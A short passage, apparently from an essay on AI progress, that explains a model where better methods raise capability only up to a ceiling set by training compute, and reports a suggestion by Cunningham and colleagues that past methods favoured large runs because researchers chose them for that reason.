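Here A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Better methods help only until A reaches T, and then capability stops rising until training runs get larger. A company with fixed training compute couldn't get past that point, no matter how many AI researchers it had.

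Cunningham and colleagues suggest another possible reason past methods worked best in large runs. Companies were planning larger runs, so they may have looked for methods that suited them. If so, past gains depended on scale partly because of what researchers chose to work on. Once hardware stopped improving, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that save compute at the scale they already had.
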